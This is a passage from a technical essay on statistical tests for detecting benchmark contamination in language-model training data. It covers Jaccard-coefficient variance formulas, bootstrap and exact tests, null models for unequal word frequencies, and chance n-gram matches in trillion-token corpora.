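The table compares the three variances when both sets have the same probability. The false positive rates are for a two-sided 5% test that uses the printed variance in a very large universe. They are derived here from the formulas, not taken from a published result. The last column gives what Chung and colleagues observed when they ran the normal formula on simulated independent sets, with 2,000 comparisons at each probability and a universe of 100.

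| p = q | σ² if p and q are known | σ² as printed | σ² with estimated margins | False positive rate with the printed σ² | Simulated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.262 | 0.215 | 0.249 | 6.8% | Not described |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.165 | 0.235 | 10.0% | Too lenient |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 9.0% | Too lenient |
| 0.7 | 0.273 | 0.158 | 0.126 | 2.8% | Slightly too strict |
| 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.027 | Below 0.01% | Slightly too strict |

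The printed variance is too small at 0.3 and 0.5 and too large at 0.7, and the simulated test erred in the corresponding direction each time. At 0.9, the derivation predicts a test that is far too strict, but the simulated test was only slightly too strict. However, the normal curve fits poorly there because only about one element in a universe of 100 is in neither set.

A larger universe would not remove the normal formula's error, because the ratio of the printed variance to the correct one does not depend on m. Chung and colleagues suggest instead that the formula is too lenient because their universe was finite, and *Test for Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity coefficients*, the R Project help page for the package, likewise warns that it may be inaccurate "depending on the input vector size". The error also gets worse for small p-values. With p = q = 0.5, a result whose p-value should be 0.001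 gets about 0.00014.

Deleting only the extra factor would make the test too strict. At p = q = 0.5, its false positive rate would fall to about 1.6%, because the variance for known p and q is 1.5 times the variance for estimated margins.

The paper also misprints the p-value as 2Φ(z) − 1, where z is the centred coefficient divided by its standard deviation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For z = 1.96 this gives 0.95 instead of the two-sided p-value of 0.05, and for negative z it gives a negative number. The correct expression is 2(1 − Φ(|z|)), or 1 − Φ(z) for the one-sided test that suits contamination. In *jaccard* version 0.1.0, the function *Compute p-value using an asymptotic approximation* avoids this error by squaring z and taking the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution, which is equivalent to the correct two-sided expression. However,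 it includes the factor (1 − q₂), so its p-values have the errors in the table.

In *An improved asymptotic test for the Jaccard similarity index for binary data*, Koeneman and Cavanaugh (2022) propose a different large-sample test and report that its false positive rate stays much closer to the stated level.

### What the bootstrap resamples

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. We write each set as a row of m ones and zeros, with a one for every element that the set contains. The procedure then has four steps:

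1. Calculate the centred coefficient of the two observed rows.
2. Draw m entries with replacement from the first row to make a new row, and do the same separately for the second.
3. Calculate the centred coefficient of the new rows, using their own sizes to estimate its expected value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is the share of resampled coefficients at least as far from zero as the observed one.

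A row contains only ones and zeros, so drawing from it with replacement makes each element present with probability a/m. The bootstrap therefore simulates the exact test with random margins. For the two sets of four that share three elements in a universe of 10, its p-value approaches the exact test's 0.033 as B grows.

Resampling preserves the size of the universe and, on average, the sizes of the two sets. It deliberately removes any connection between the two rows, but it also removes two features of text that a realistic null model would need. Every n-gram becomes equally likely, so "in the ocean" is no more common than "bags floating in", and neighbouring n-grams no longer tend to occur together.

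Snijders and colleagues show how much the second loss can matter. They studied 115 pairs of psychotherapists and clients, who each marked which of eight descriptions fitted the client's problem. When they simulated unrelated pairs by drawing each description independently, J had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.19. They then matched every client's full set of answers with every therapist's, which kept the links between related descriptions. The mean was almost the same, at 0.39, but the standard deviation rose to 0.22. If both distributions were normal, a one-sided 5% cut-off from the first simulation would flag about 8% of the pairs in the second. A text has hundreds of overlapping n-grams, compared with only eight descriptions here, and bootstraps that resample whole documents are one way to keep the dependence between them.

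Unlike the bootstrap, a permutation test draws without replacement. It shuffles the ones and zeros in a row, so the size of the set never changes. With more shuffles, its p-value approaches that of the hypergeometric test, 0.119 in the example. Both procedures break the link between the two sets, but the permutation test fixes the margins while the bootstrap lets them vary, so more resampling does not bring their p-values closer together.

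The package's default lies between the two. The function *Compute p-value using the bootstrap procedure* keeps the first set fixed and resamples only the second, whereas the published algorithm resamples both. In the example, this raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.0498. When the sets differ in size, the result can also depend on which set the user enters first.

This default may explain a small discrepancy in the published results. Chung and colleagues ran the bootstrap and the concentration algorithm on the 1,378 pairs of Vanuatu birds and called the p-values almost identical, with a mean squared difference of 0.000115. With 5,000 resamples, random error in the bootstrap accounts for at most 0.00005 of that, so the two methods also differed systematically, as they would if one of them held a set fixed.

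### How many resamples a small p-value needs

The smallest nonzero p-value that B resamples can produce is 1/B. If no resampled coefficient is as extreme as the observed one, the published algorithm returns zero, which overstates the evidence. The package returns 1/B instead. With its default of 1,000 resamples, it cannot return a p-value below 0.001, even for two identical long sets.

This limit matters most when there are many comparisons. Madrigal-Roca and Kelly (2025), in *Are you with me?*, used the package to look for pairs of chromosome inversions that occur together unusually often or rarely in monkeyflowers. With 10,000 resamples, their p-values could not fall below 0.0001, but the simplest correction for their 3,764 comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.000013. A developer who applied the same correction to 10,000 benchmark items would need at least 200,000 resamples per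 item before any result could be significant.

Chung and colleagues suggest pooling the resampled coefficients from many pairs to reach smaller p-values. This is reasonable only for pairs with similar set sizes, because the spread of the centred coefficient depends on set size. In the table, its variance is nine times as large at p = q = 0.1 as at p = q = 0.9.

Random error also affects p-values well above the limit. With B resamples, the bootstrap estimate of a true p-value p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/B). For a p-value of 0.0498 and 1,000 resamples, this is about 0.007, so one run might give 0.043 and the next 0.057. Fixing the random seed in advance keeps a developer from choosing between them.

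### The measure concentration algorithm

Most configurations in the exact test are extremely improbable. The measure concentration algorithm visits the probable ones and stops when it has covered nearly all of the probability.

The concentration algorithm starts near the average configuration and climbs to a most probable one. In the universe of 10 with p = q = 0.4, it can reach two elements in both sets, two in each set alone and four in neither. This configuration has a probability of 2.7%, as do two others. The algorithm then adds neighbouring configurations, each made by moving one element to a different category. For example, moving an element from "first set only" to "both sets" gives three shared elements. The search continues until the configurations visited have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen by the user.

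The algorithm computes S, the total probability of the visited configurations that are at least as extreme as the observed overlap. The exact p-value is at least S, because it includes every term in S, and at most S + ε, because the unvisited configurations have a total probability of at most ε. These bounds are guaranteed, whereas the bootstrap gives only a standard error. In the package, *Compute p-value using the exact solution* runs the same search with the tolerance set to zero, so it visits every configuration.

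With p = q = 0.5 and a universe of 500, a normal approximation suggests that about 390,000 of the 21 million configurations account for all but 0.00001 of the probability. This number grows as the universe size to the power 1.5, while the number of configurations in the exact test grows as the cube.

However, the bound limits only absolute error, so a very small p-value can still be far off in relative terms. Suppose a test item with 100 n-grams and a document with 1,000 share two of them, out of a billion possible n-grams. The expected overlap is 100 × 1,000 / 10⁹ = 0.0001 n-grams, and the probability of two or more is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. At the default tolerance of 0.00001, the search may omit most or all of the configurations that make up this probability. It then guarantees only that the p-value is no more than about 0.00001, which might not be significant after correcting for tens of thousands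 of items.

The function *Compute p-value using the Measure Concentration Algorithm* has three options for handling the unvisited probability. The option "lower" returns S, and "upper" adds all the unvisited probability to S. The default, "average", divides S by the visited probability, which assumes that extreme configurations are as common outside the search as inside. They are usually more common outside, because extreme overlaps are improbable. Only "upper" is certain not to understate the p-value, so it is safer when a small value would lead to an accusation of contamination.

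### Calibration and speed

In the simulations with a universe of 100, the exact test, the bootstrap with 500 resamples and the concentration algorithm all produced p-values that Chung and colleagues describe as uniform at every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. This is good evidence that the three methods work at ordinary significance levels. If a test should reject 5% of true null hypotheses, 2,000 comparisons estimate its actual rejection rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is precise enough to detect the normal formula's rate of 9% or 10%. The simulations give almost no information about a threshold such as 0.0001, because a correct test would produce a p-value that small only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

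A second set of simulations examined the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that a test declares significant. Chung and colleagues compared one set with 2,000 others in a universe of 200, with p = 0.5, and made 25%, 50% or 75% of the others independent of it. They repeated each case 20 times. The bootstrap and the concentration algorithm kept the false discovery rate at or below its intended level, and the bootstrap was slightly conservative. The normal formula exceeded that level, as expected, because its variance is 25% too small at p = 0.5. All these simulations drew their data from the independence null, so they show that the better approximations calculate its p-values correctly, but not whether it describes real sets.

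The timings for a universe of 500 are as follows.

| Method | Setting | Average time | Error in a p-value near 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | All configurations | 41.5 s | None |
| Concentration algorithm | Tolerance 0.00001 | 0.45 s | At most 0.00001 |
| Bootstrap | 2,500 resamples | 0.09 s | Standard error 0.004 |
| Normal formula | None | Almost instant | Depends on p and q |

The bootstrap looks five times as fast as the concentration algorithm but is far less precise. Reducing its standard error to 0.00001 at a p-value of 0.05 would require about 475 million resamples, which would take nearly five hours at the measured speed. The help page recommends either method, and the package defaults to the concentration algorithm, which is the better choice for a universe of a few hundred elements.

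### From hundreds of elements to billions

Chung and colleagues recommend at least five to ten resamples for every element in the universe. That is 140 to 280 resamples for 28 islands, but five to ten billion for a billion n-grams, and each resample has to redraw a row of a billion entries. The work grows with the square of the universe's size. At the measured speed, a single comparison of a billion n-grams with five resamples per element would take about 11,000 years, and a corpus of trillions of tokens can contain many more than a billion distinct n-grams.

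The advice is also statistically unnecessary. The precision of a bootstrap p-value depends on the p-value and the number of resamples, not on the size of the universe. A program also doesn't need to draw the entries one at a time. All elements are interchangeable under the independence null, so the program can draw the four category counts directly, in time that hardly depends on the size of the universe.

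If the set sizes are fixed, simulation is unnecessary. An item with 100 n-grams can share between 0 and 100 of them with a document, so the hypergeometric test sums at most 101 probabilities, even if there are a trillion possible n-grams. The heavy computation comes from letting the set sizes vary, which is less suitable for testing contamination.

When matches are rare, an even simpler approximation is available. The Poisson distribution describes the number of events when there are many opportunities and each is improbable. Its only parameter is the expected number of matches, λ, which is ab/m under the independence null. The p-values for at least one and at least two matches are

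P(X ≥ 1) = 1 − e^(−λ)

P(X ≥ 2) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

In the earlier example of 100 n-grams with a match probability of 0.001 each, λ is 0.1. The formulas give 0.095 and 0.0047, close to the binomial values. Le Cam's inequality limits the error in any such probability to the sum of the squared individual probabilities, here 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001. The n-grams can have different match probabilities as long as each is small, and λ is then their sum.

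The normal formula fails badly in the same case because the number of matches doesn't follow a bell curve. The choice of variance formula hardly matters, since all three versions are nearly equal when p and q are this small. The number of matches has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a single match lies 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and gets a one-sided p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.095. Two matches get a p-value of about one in a billion instead of one in 200. Even with 20 expected matches, the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.013 for 30 or more, while the Poisson value is 0.022.

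The Poisson formula still requires matches to be nearly independent, and matches between overlapping n-grams are not. If an item and a document both quote the same 20-word sentence, they share thirteen 8-grams. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives thirteen or more matches a probability of about 10⁻²³, although a single shared quotation is enough to produce them. Counting each unbroken run of matches once removes most of this clustering. λ is then the expected number of runs that unrelated texts share, which has to be estimated from real text because ab/m gives the expected number of individual n-gram matches.

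## Common words and rare words: why unequal frequencies break the simple test

The exact test, the bootstrap and the concentration algorithm all calculate p-values for the independence null, in which every element has the same chance of entering a set. But some words are far more likely to appear in a text than others. Two English texts written independently will both contain "the", "of" and "because", and a test that gives these words the same probability as "bagpipe" underestimates how likely this overlap is by chance.

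### The size of the error

Give each element k its own probabilities, p_k of appearing in the first text and q_k of appearing in the second. If the texts are unrelated, both contain the element with probability p_k·q_k, so the expected intersection is

E(X) = Σ p_k q_k

The independence null replaces every p_k with the average p̄ and every q_k with the average q̄, and so expects m·p̄·q̄ shared elements in a universe of m. To compare the two expectations, write each probability as its average plus a deviation and multiply out. The cross terms sum to zero, which leaves

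Σ p_k q_k = m·p̄·q̄ + m·cov(p, q)

Here cov(p, q) is the covariance, the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when words that are common in one text are also common in the other, as they usually are in two texts in the same language.

Suppose the universe has 1,000 word types (distinct words). 
The 100 common types each appear in a given text with probability 0.9, and the 900 rare types each appear with probability 1/90. A text then contains about 90 common types and 10 rare ones, so the average probability that a type appears is 0.1.

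| Expected for two unrelated texts | Independence null | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared common types | 1 | 81 |
| Shared rare types | 9 | 0.1 |
| All shared types | 10 | 81.1 |
| Jaccard coefficient | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Multiplying the covariance, 0.0711, by 1,000 gives the gap of 71.1 types. If two such texts contain exactly 100 types each and share 81, the hypergeometric test returns a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸¹. The test would flag practically every pair of unrelated texts. A more precise calculation would not help, because the p-value is correct for a null model that does not describe text.

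Adjusting for the sizes of the sets does not solve the problem. Mainali and colleagues (2017) corrected the old one-half model by giving each species its actual prevalence. This fixes the averages p̄ and q̄ but still treats every site as equally likely to hold a given species. Large islands hold more species than small ones, so two species that don't affect each other will still occur together on the large ones. Common words correspond to large islands, so two unrelated sets of text will still share them.

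The covariance is zero if either text draws all its elements with equal probability, which is why the hypergeometric test requires only one of the two sets to be uniformly random. The covariance can also be negative. If one text is computer code and the other a medical case report, each might have 100 common types, none of which are common in the other. The expected overlap is then about 2.1 types, well below the 10 that the independence null predicts, so the test would miss a copied passage that added several shared types.

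With unequal probabilities, the number of shared elements follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials that have different success probabilities. It has no short formula, but a program can build it up one element at a time. Let r_k = p_k·q_k, and let P_k(x) be the probability that exactly x of the first k elements are shared. Then

P_k(x) = P_{k−1}(x)·(1 − r_k) + P_{k−1}(x − 1)·r_k

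The first term covers the case where element k is not shared and the count stays at x. The second covers the case where it is shared and the count rises from x − 1 to x. For two elements, a common one (r = 0.81) and a rare one (r = 0.01), the probabilities of zero, one and two shared elements are 0.188, 0.804 and 0.008.

The variance of the count is Σ r_k(1 − r_k), or 15.5 in the example, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9. A one-sided 5% test would flag a pair of texts that shared about 88 types or more. The test needs the right variance as well as the right mean, because a Poisson distribution with the same mean of 81.1 has a standard deviation of 9, which would raise the threshold to about 96 types.

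### Words that come in bursts

Even a correct frequency for every word would not be enough, because a word's chance of appearing depends on the rest of the text. Linguists call the tendency of a word to recur once a writer has used it burstiness. Church measured it in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000) by cutting newswire stories in half and checking whether words from the first half reappeared in the second. The table gives some results for Associated Press stories from 1990.

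| Word | Share of all stories with the word in the second half | Share if the first half contains it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.8% | 71% | 90 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 37 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 23 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3 |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 2.6 |

Church also gives the raw counts for "hostages". Of 78,487 stories, 1,143 had the word in the first half and 1,195 had it in the second. If the halves were independent, about 17 stories would have it in both, but 638 did.

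A set records each word only once, so repetition within a text does not itself raise the Jaccard coefficient. But a word often recurs because of the text's topic, and two texts can share a topic without either copying the other. Church also examined words that were absent from the first half of a story but present in other stories on similar subjects. These words were more likely than usual to appear in the second half, though less likely than words the story had already used. A benchmark question and a web page on the same subject should likewise be more likely than usual to share words.

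Suppose that 2% of texts are about one topic, and that each of 20 specialist words appears in half of those texts and nowhere else. Each word then appears in 1% of all texts. Under a Poisson-binomial null with these frequencies, two texts share 20 × 0.01² = 0.002 of these words on average, and the probability that they share two or more is about two in a million. But in one random pair in 2,500, both texts are on the topic, and such a pair shares five of the words on average. The true probability of sharing two or more is therefore about 0.0004, or 200 times the calculated value. If both texts are known to be on the topic, the probability is 98%.

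Burstiness also makes frequencies harder to measure. Church plotted how many times "said" occurs in each of the 500 documents of the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English. Some news and fiction texts contain it more than 15 times and some scholarly ones hardly at all, a much wider spread than a Poisson distribution would produce. A word that occurs once per document on average would appear in 63% of documents under a Poisson model, but in only 25% if each document that contained it had it exactly four times. A null model for sets should therefore use the number of documents that contain an n-gram, not its total number of occurrences.

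Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, concludes that because people never choose words randomly, a null hypothesis of randomness is never true, and a test on a large enough corpus will almost always reject it. The covariance formula gives an idea of how large the corpus must be. When both texts have the same word probabilities, the correct expectation is 1 + v² times the simple one, where v is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by their mean. In the example with 1,000 types, this factor is 8.1. If v were only 0.1, far less than in any real language, the factor would be 1.01. With λ expected matches between rare words, the excess would then be 0.01λ and the standard deviation about √λ, so the excess would typically become significant once λ reached about 27,000.

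Koplenig (2019) goes further and argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance testing, because collections of text do not meet the assumptions needed to generalise from a sample to a language. A contamination test has the narrower purpose of checking whether an item overlaps with a corpus more than a comparable clean item would. The result can be negative even though language is not random. Kilgarriff's argument therefore rules out random word choice as the null model, but not other null models.

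### Which totals to hold fixed

Ecologists have argued over a similar problem since the 1970s. Jared Diamond proposed in 1975 that competition had shaped the bird communities of islands near New Guinea, partly because some similar species never shared an island. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that chance could produce such patterns. They compared real archipelagos with random ones in which each species occupied the same number of islands, and each island held the same number of species, as in the real data. Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that competition might already have influenced these totals, so a null model that kept them fixed could hide part of its effect. In 2022, Mainali and colleagues still described "considerable debate" over what to randomise and what to hold fixed.

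For text, the counterpart of the archipelago is a table with a row for each document and a column for each word or n-gram. Holding the row and column totals fixed keeps the number of distinct words in each document and the number of documents containing each word the same. A word like "the" then stays common in every random table, so sharing it no longer counts as evidence.

Diamond and Gilpin's objection applies here too. If a benchmark question leaks and 1,000 websites copy it, its n-grams occur in at least 1,000 documents. A null model based on word frequencies in this corpus would then treat those n-grams as common phrases that are likely to match by chance. Apple's exemption for common n-grams carries the same risk. Taking the frequencies from text written before the benchmark existed would avoid this problem.

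### Swap randomisation

To generate random tables with the same totals, data miners and ecologists use swaps. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2020) sets out the standard procedure, which is as follows for documents and words:

1. Pick at random a document s that contains a word x, and a document t that contains a word y.
2. If s lacks y and t lacks x, exchange the two words, so that s contains y and t contains x. Otherwise leave the table as it is.
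3. Repeat until the table is thoroughly mixed, then record how many words the two documents of interest share.
4. Generate many such tables. The p-value is the share of them in which the overlap is at least as large as the real one.

Each swap leaves every total unchanged. According to *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks* (2009), repeated swaps can reach every table with the same totals. Counting failed attempts as steps makes all these tables equally likely in the long run.

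Suppose document A contains "the", "ocean" and "plastic", document B contains "the", "ocean" and "salt", and document C contains "the" and "tax". There are 12 possible tables with the same number of words in each document and the same number of documents containing each word. A and B both contain "ocean" in six of them, A and C in three, and B and C in three. The probability that A and B share two words is therefore 6/12, and the p-value is 0.5. All the evidence comes from "ocean", because A and B share "the" in every table.

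The method cannot test overlap with only two documents. A word that both contain has a column total of two, so it must stay in both, and a word that neither contains must stay out of both, so swaps can only exchange the unshared words. In the earlier example of two sets of four elements that share three, the only possible swap exchanges the two unshared elements, which leaves the Jaccard coefficient at 0.6. The overlap is the same in every random table, so the p-value is always 1. The two texts alone don't show whether their shared words are common or rare, so that information has to come from other documents.

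How long to keep swapping is uncertain. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) found no theoretical results on how fast swapping converges. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014) describes the most common practice in ecology, where researchers attempt 30,000 swaps to create the first random table and then make each further table with a single swap. Consecutive tables are then almost identical, so a thousand of them provide far less information than a thousand independent ones. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023) contrasts this "sequential" method with "independent" swapping, which restarts from the original table each time. For text, 30,000 swaps would be far too few, because a sample of 10,000 documents with 300 distinct words each has three million entries to mix, and 30,000 swaps move at most 2% of them. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* offers a faster method, which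 takes two rows, pools the items that only one of them has, and redistributes them so that each row keeps its total.

Ordinary swaps also break up topics, since "hostages" can move into a recipe. More elaborate null models preserve more of the structure:

- *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* extends the method to tables whose rows fall into clusters, which for text could be topics.
- *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) restricts swaps to cases in which the two rows or the two columns have equal totals. This also preserves the way common and rare words are spread over long and short documents.
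- Fout, Fosdick and Hitt (2020), in *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices*, give every cell a weight that makes an entry there more or less likely. A weight of zero rules the entry out, which would suit a document older than the event that a phrase describes.

Each refinement needs more data, such as a reliable topic label for every document. It also increases the risk that Diamond and Gilpin pointed out. If pages are grouped into a topic because they all copied the same benchmark, keeping that topic intact hides the leak.

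### Keeping frequencies only on average

*Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* relaxes the constraint, so that the totals only have to be right on average. Among all the random processes that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further structure. Each cell of the table is then independent of the others, and document i contains word k with probability

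a_i·b_k / (1 + a_i·b_k)

The factor a_i is larger for documents with more distinct words, and b_k is larger for words that appear in more documents. A program adjusts the factors until the expected totals match the observed ones. The resulting probabilities are the p_k and q_k of the Poisson-binomial distribution, so the recursion above gives the p-value for any two documents without simulation. The method needs only the table's totals, so it is practical for a corpus too large to shuffle.

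Two texts are still not enough to estimate the frequencies, because the overlap between them can never exceed the expected overlap when they are the only source of those frequencies. If we fit the model to the two sets of four, the three shared elements each get a probability of 1 in both sets, and the two unshared elements each get a probability of 0.5 in both. The expected overlap is then 3 + 2 × 0.25 = 3.5, which is more than the observed overlap of 3.

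| Null model | What it preserves | Data it needs | Result with two texts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric | The sizes of the two sets | The two sets and the size of the universe | A p-value, but far too small for ordinary text |
| Poisson-binomial | A frequency for each word | Frequencies from other documents | Frequencies unknown |
| Swap randomisation | Both sets of totals, exactly | A table of many documents | P-value always 1 |
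| Maximum entropy | Both sets of totals, on average | The totals for many documents | Expected overlap at least as large as the observed one |

The models in the last three rows stop common words from counting as evidence of a leak. In their basic form, they don't account for topics or the dependence between overlapping n-grams.

### Whether rarity weights amount to a test

Model developers deal with unequal frequencies by giving rare n-grams more weight. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe decon, a program for removing benchmark items from the later stages of a model's training data. It samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark n-grams. After a hit, it extends the match in both directions and drops a benchmark item from consideration once 11 n-grams have failed to match. It then calculates a weighted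 form of containment:

O = (sum of idf over the shared n-grams) / (sum of idf over all the item's n-grams)

Inverse document frequency, or idf, is usually log(N/d) for an n-gram that occurs in d of N documents. Suppose a question has five common n-grams with weight 2 and five rare ones with weight 10. If a training document contains only the common ones, ordinary containment is 0.5, but the weighted overlap O is 10/60, or 0.17. If it contains only the rare ones, containment is still 0.5, but O is 50/60, or 0.83.

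The final score combines separate overlaps for the question, the answer and any passage. For an item with a question and an answer, the default weights are 0.75 for the question and 0.25 for the answer. If the question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, some of its weight shifts to the other parts. A further adjustment lowers the scores of short items unless they match perfectly.

One of the length rules seems to be misprinted. Ettinger and colleagues write that short texts "require stronger matches", but their formula leaves O unchanged for matches of up to 20 tokens and multiplies it by 0.8 for matches of 50 or more, which makes it harder for long texts to qualify. The rule would have the stated effect if the factor applied to the threshold instead.

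There is a good statistical reason for the weighting. If d/N is the probability that an unrelated document contains an n-gram, then idf is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the n-grams are independent, the sum of idf over the shared ones is minus the logarithm of the probability that an unrelated document contains them all. This sum is close to the best possible statistic for detecting a copy. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed matches and misses if the item leaked, divided by their probability if the document is unrelated. If each n-gram of a leaked item survives editing with probability s, each match adds idf + log s to the logarithm of this ratio, and each miss adds approximately log(1 − s).

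However, the score is not a p-value, because nobody has worked out its distribution for clean items. Ettinger and colleagues set the threshold by inspecting matches and balancing missed leaks against false alarms. They write that the probability of a substantial overlap is low and that degenerate cases "have not been observed in practice", but give no rate. Dividing by the item's total weight also discards information about the length of the match. A match on 60% of ten n-grams gets the same O as a match on 60% of 500, although chance is a much less plausible explanation for the longer match. The length rules compensate for this only roughly.

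The weights may also measure how rare a phrase is in the benchmarks instead of in English generally. Ettinger and colleagues compute the idf sums while building the index, which contains only benchmark text. If they also count document frequencies there, a common phrase like "in the ocean" gets the maximum weight when only one benchmark question uses it.

Even frequencies from a general corpus would miss the effect of topic. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common in Church's data, so their idf values are similar, at 6.4 and 6.0 bits. In a story that has already used the word, these values fall to 1.9 bits for "Kennedy" and 4.4 for "except". When two texts have the same subject, a shared name is therefore much weaker evidence of copying than its rarity suggests.

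*K2-Horizon* used the same program in 2026 but increased the n-gram length for questions from the default of five tokens to eight. This leaves fewer chance matches, but *K2-Horizon*, like *Olmo 3*, does not estimate how many chance matches score above its cut-off. Its match counts also show a form of burstiness. The 565 matches with one set of reasoning problems, on causal judgement, came from only 32 documents, or about 18 per document. A test that treated these matches as 565 independent events would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

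The same counts provide a rough check on false alarms. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, or for the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. If 1.3% of clean questions crossed the cut-off by chance, the probability of finding no matches among these 228 would be about 5%, so the rate for questions of this kind is probably lower. This estimate does not apply to MMLU, which has many shorter questions with more generic wording.

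## Very large corpora and long strings: how likely a chance match is

A corpus of trillions of tokens gives an improbable string many opportunities to occur by chance. But the number of possible strings is larger still, so almost any match will be significant in a test that counts them all, even if the test uses the right word frequencies.

### Which strings could have occurred

The hypergeometric p-value depends heavily on m, the size of the universe. In the table, two sets of four elements again share three, so J is always 0.6.

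| Universe | Possible second sets | Of these, sharing three or more | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 3,921,225 | 385 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 41.4 billion | 3,985 | 0.0000001 |

When the universe is large, making its size m ten times larger divides the p-value by about 1,000, because the second set has to share three elements with the first and each match becomes a tenth as likely. An analyst who can choose the universe freely can therefore make almost any overlap significant.

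If the universe for n-grams is every string that the vocabulary allows, a chance match looks less likely than it is, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that nobody would write. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses a model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which can form about 10⁴⁰ different 8-grams. If a test item has 100 8-grams and a corpus has a trillion distinct ones, the expected overlap, ab/m, is 10⁻²⁶, and a single shared 8-gram would have a p-value of 10⁻²⁶.

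Geneticists use a universe of this kind with more success. *Mash* (Ondov, Treangen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that compares genomes by their k-mers, which are n-grams of DNA letters. Under its null model, all k-mers are equally likely, so a given one appears in a genome of n letters with probability 1 − (1 − 4^(−k))^n. If this probability is p for one genome and q for another, the expected Jaccard coefficient is pq/(p + q − pq), the same θ as in the exact test. To save time, the program converts the k-mers to effectively random numbers and keeps only the s smallest in the union as a sample. If x of these belong to both genomes, the p-value is the binomial probability of at least x successes in s trials, each with probability θ.

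For two random genomes of 3 billion letters, θ is about 1/3 at k = 16, the same as in the old one-half model, but only 0.0003 at k = 21, the program's default. The null model does not account for differences in how common the four letters are, and Ondov and colleagues describe the p-value as useful for ruling out clearly insignificant results. *Mash Screen* (Ondov, Starrett and colleagues, 2019) adapts the test to containment, where the success probability is the number of distinct k-mers in the larger collection divided by the number of possible k-mers.

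Text does not fit this null model. *Mash* includes a rule for choosing k so that a random k-mer has only a small chance, such as 1%, of appearing in a genome. For a trillion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,278, the rule gives k = 3, because a random 3-gram would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing in that corpus. But when McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared human-written Wikipedia text with a training set of only 103 million words, 69% of the 3-grams in the text also appeared in the training set.

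The opposite choice, limiting the universe to n-grams that occur in the corpus, is no better, because every n-gram in the test item would then be in the corpus and the p-value would always be 1.

A more defensible universe accounts for how often people write each string. If P(s) is the probability of string s, two independent passages have the same string at a given pair of positions with probability Σ P(s)². For m equally likely strings this sum is 1/m, so we can treat its reciprocal, 1/Σ P(s)², as the effective size of a universe whose strings are not equally likely. If one of 1,000 strings makes up half of all text and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is about four strings.

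### Corpus size against string length

Suppose each additional token multiplies the effective universe by 2^h, where h is a number of bits per token. A string of L tokens from the test item then matches the string at any one corpus position with probability 2^(−hL). A corpus of N tokens has about N positions, so the expected number of chance matches is

λ = N × 2^(−hL)

This holds even if the corpus is full of repeats, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. However, the item must be independent of the corpus. The probability of at least one match cannot exceed λ, so a very small λ is enough to rule out chance.

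Choosing h is difficult. According to Dębowski's *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016), most evidence puts the entropy of natural language at about one bit per character. Scheibner and colleagues' tokens average 4.79 characters in web text, which makes about 4.8 bits per token. But Scheibner and colleagues also found that tokens keep getting easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known, for at least 10,000 characters. They infer that if a hidden variable such as the text's subject explains this improvement, the words must carry less than half a bit per character once that variable is known. That is less than 2.4 bits per token, which is the more relevant figure for two texts on the same subject. The lowest value in the table, 1.8 bits, is a cautious assumption from a study of training data discussed below.

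| Length of string | λ at 4.8 bits per token | λ at 2.4 bits | λ at 1.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 2.8 | 1.7 million | 46 million |
| 13 tokens | 0.0000002 | 405 | 90,000 |
| 23 tokens | 6 × 10⁻²² | 0.00002 | 0.3 |

These are the expected numbers of matches for one string in a corpus of a trillion tokens. For the popular length of 13 tokens, the expected number ranges from almost zero to 90,000, depending on h. The lower values of h probably overstate the number of matches between short strings, because they describe tokens that follow a long context, whereas the first few tokens of a string have little or no context.

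Corpus size matters much less. A 22-trillion-token corpus like the one in *K2-Horizon* is about 66 times as large as one of 334 billion tokens, but keeping λ the same requires strings only 1.3 tokens longer at 4.8 bits per token, or 3.4 tokens longer at 1.8 bits.

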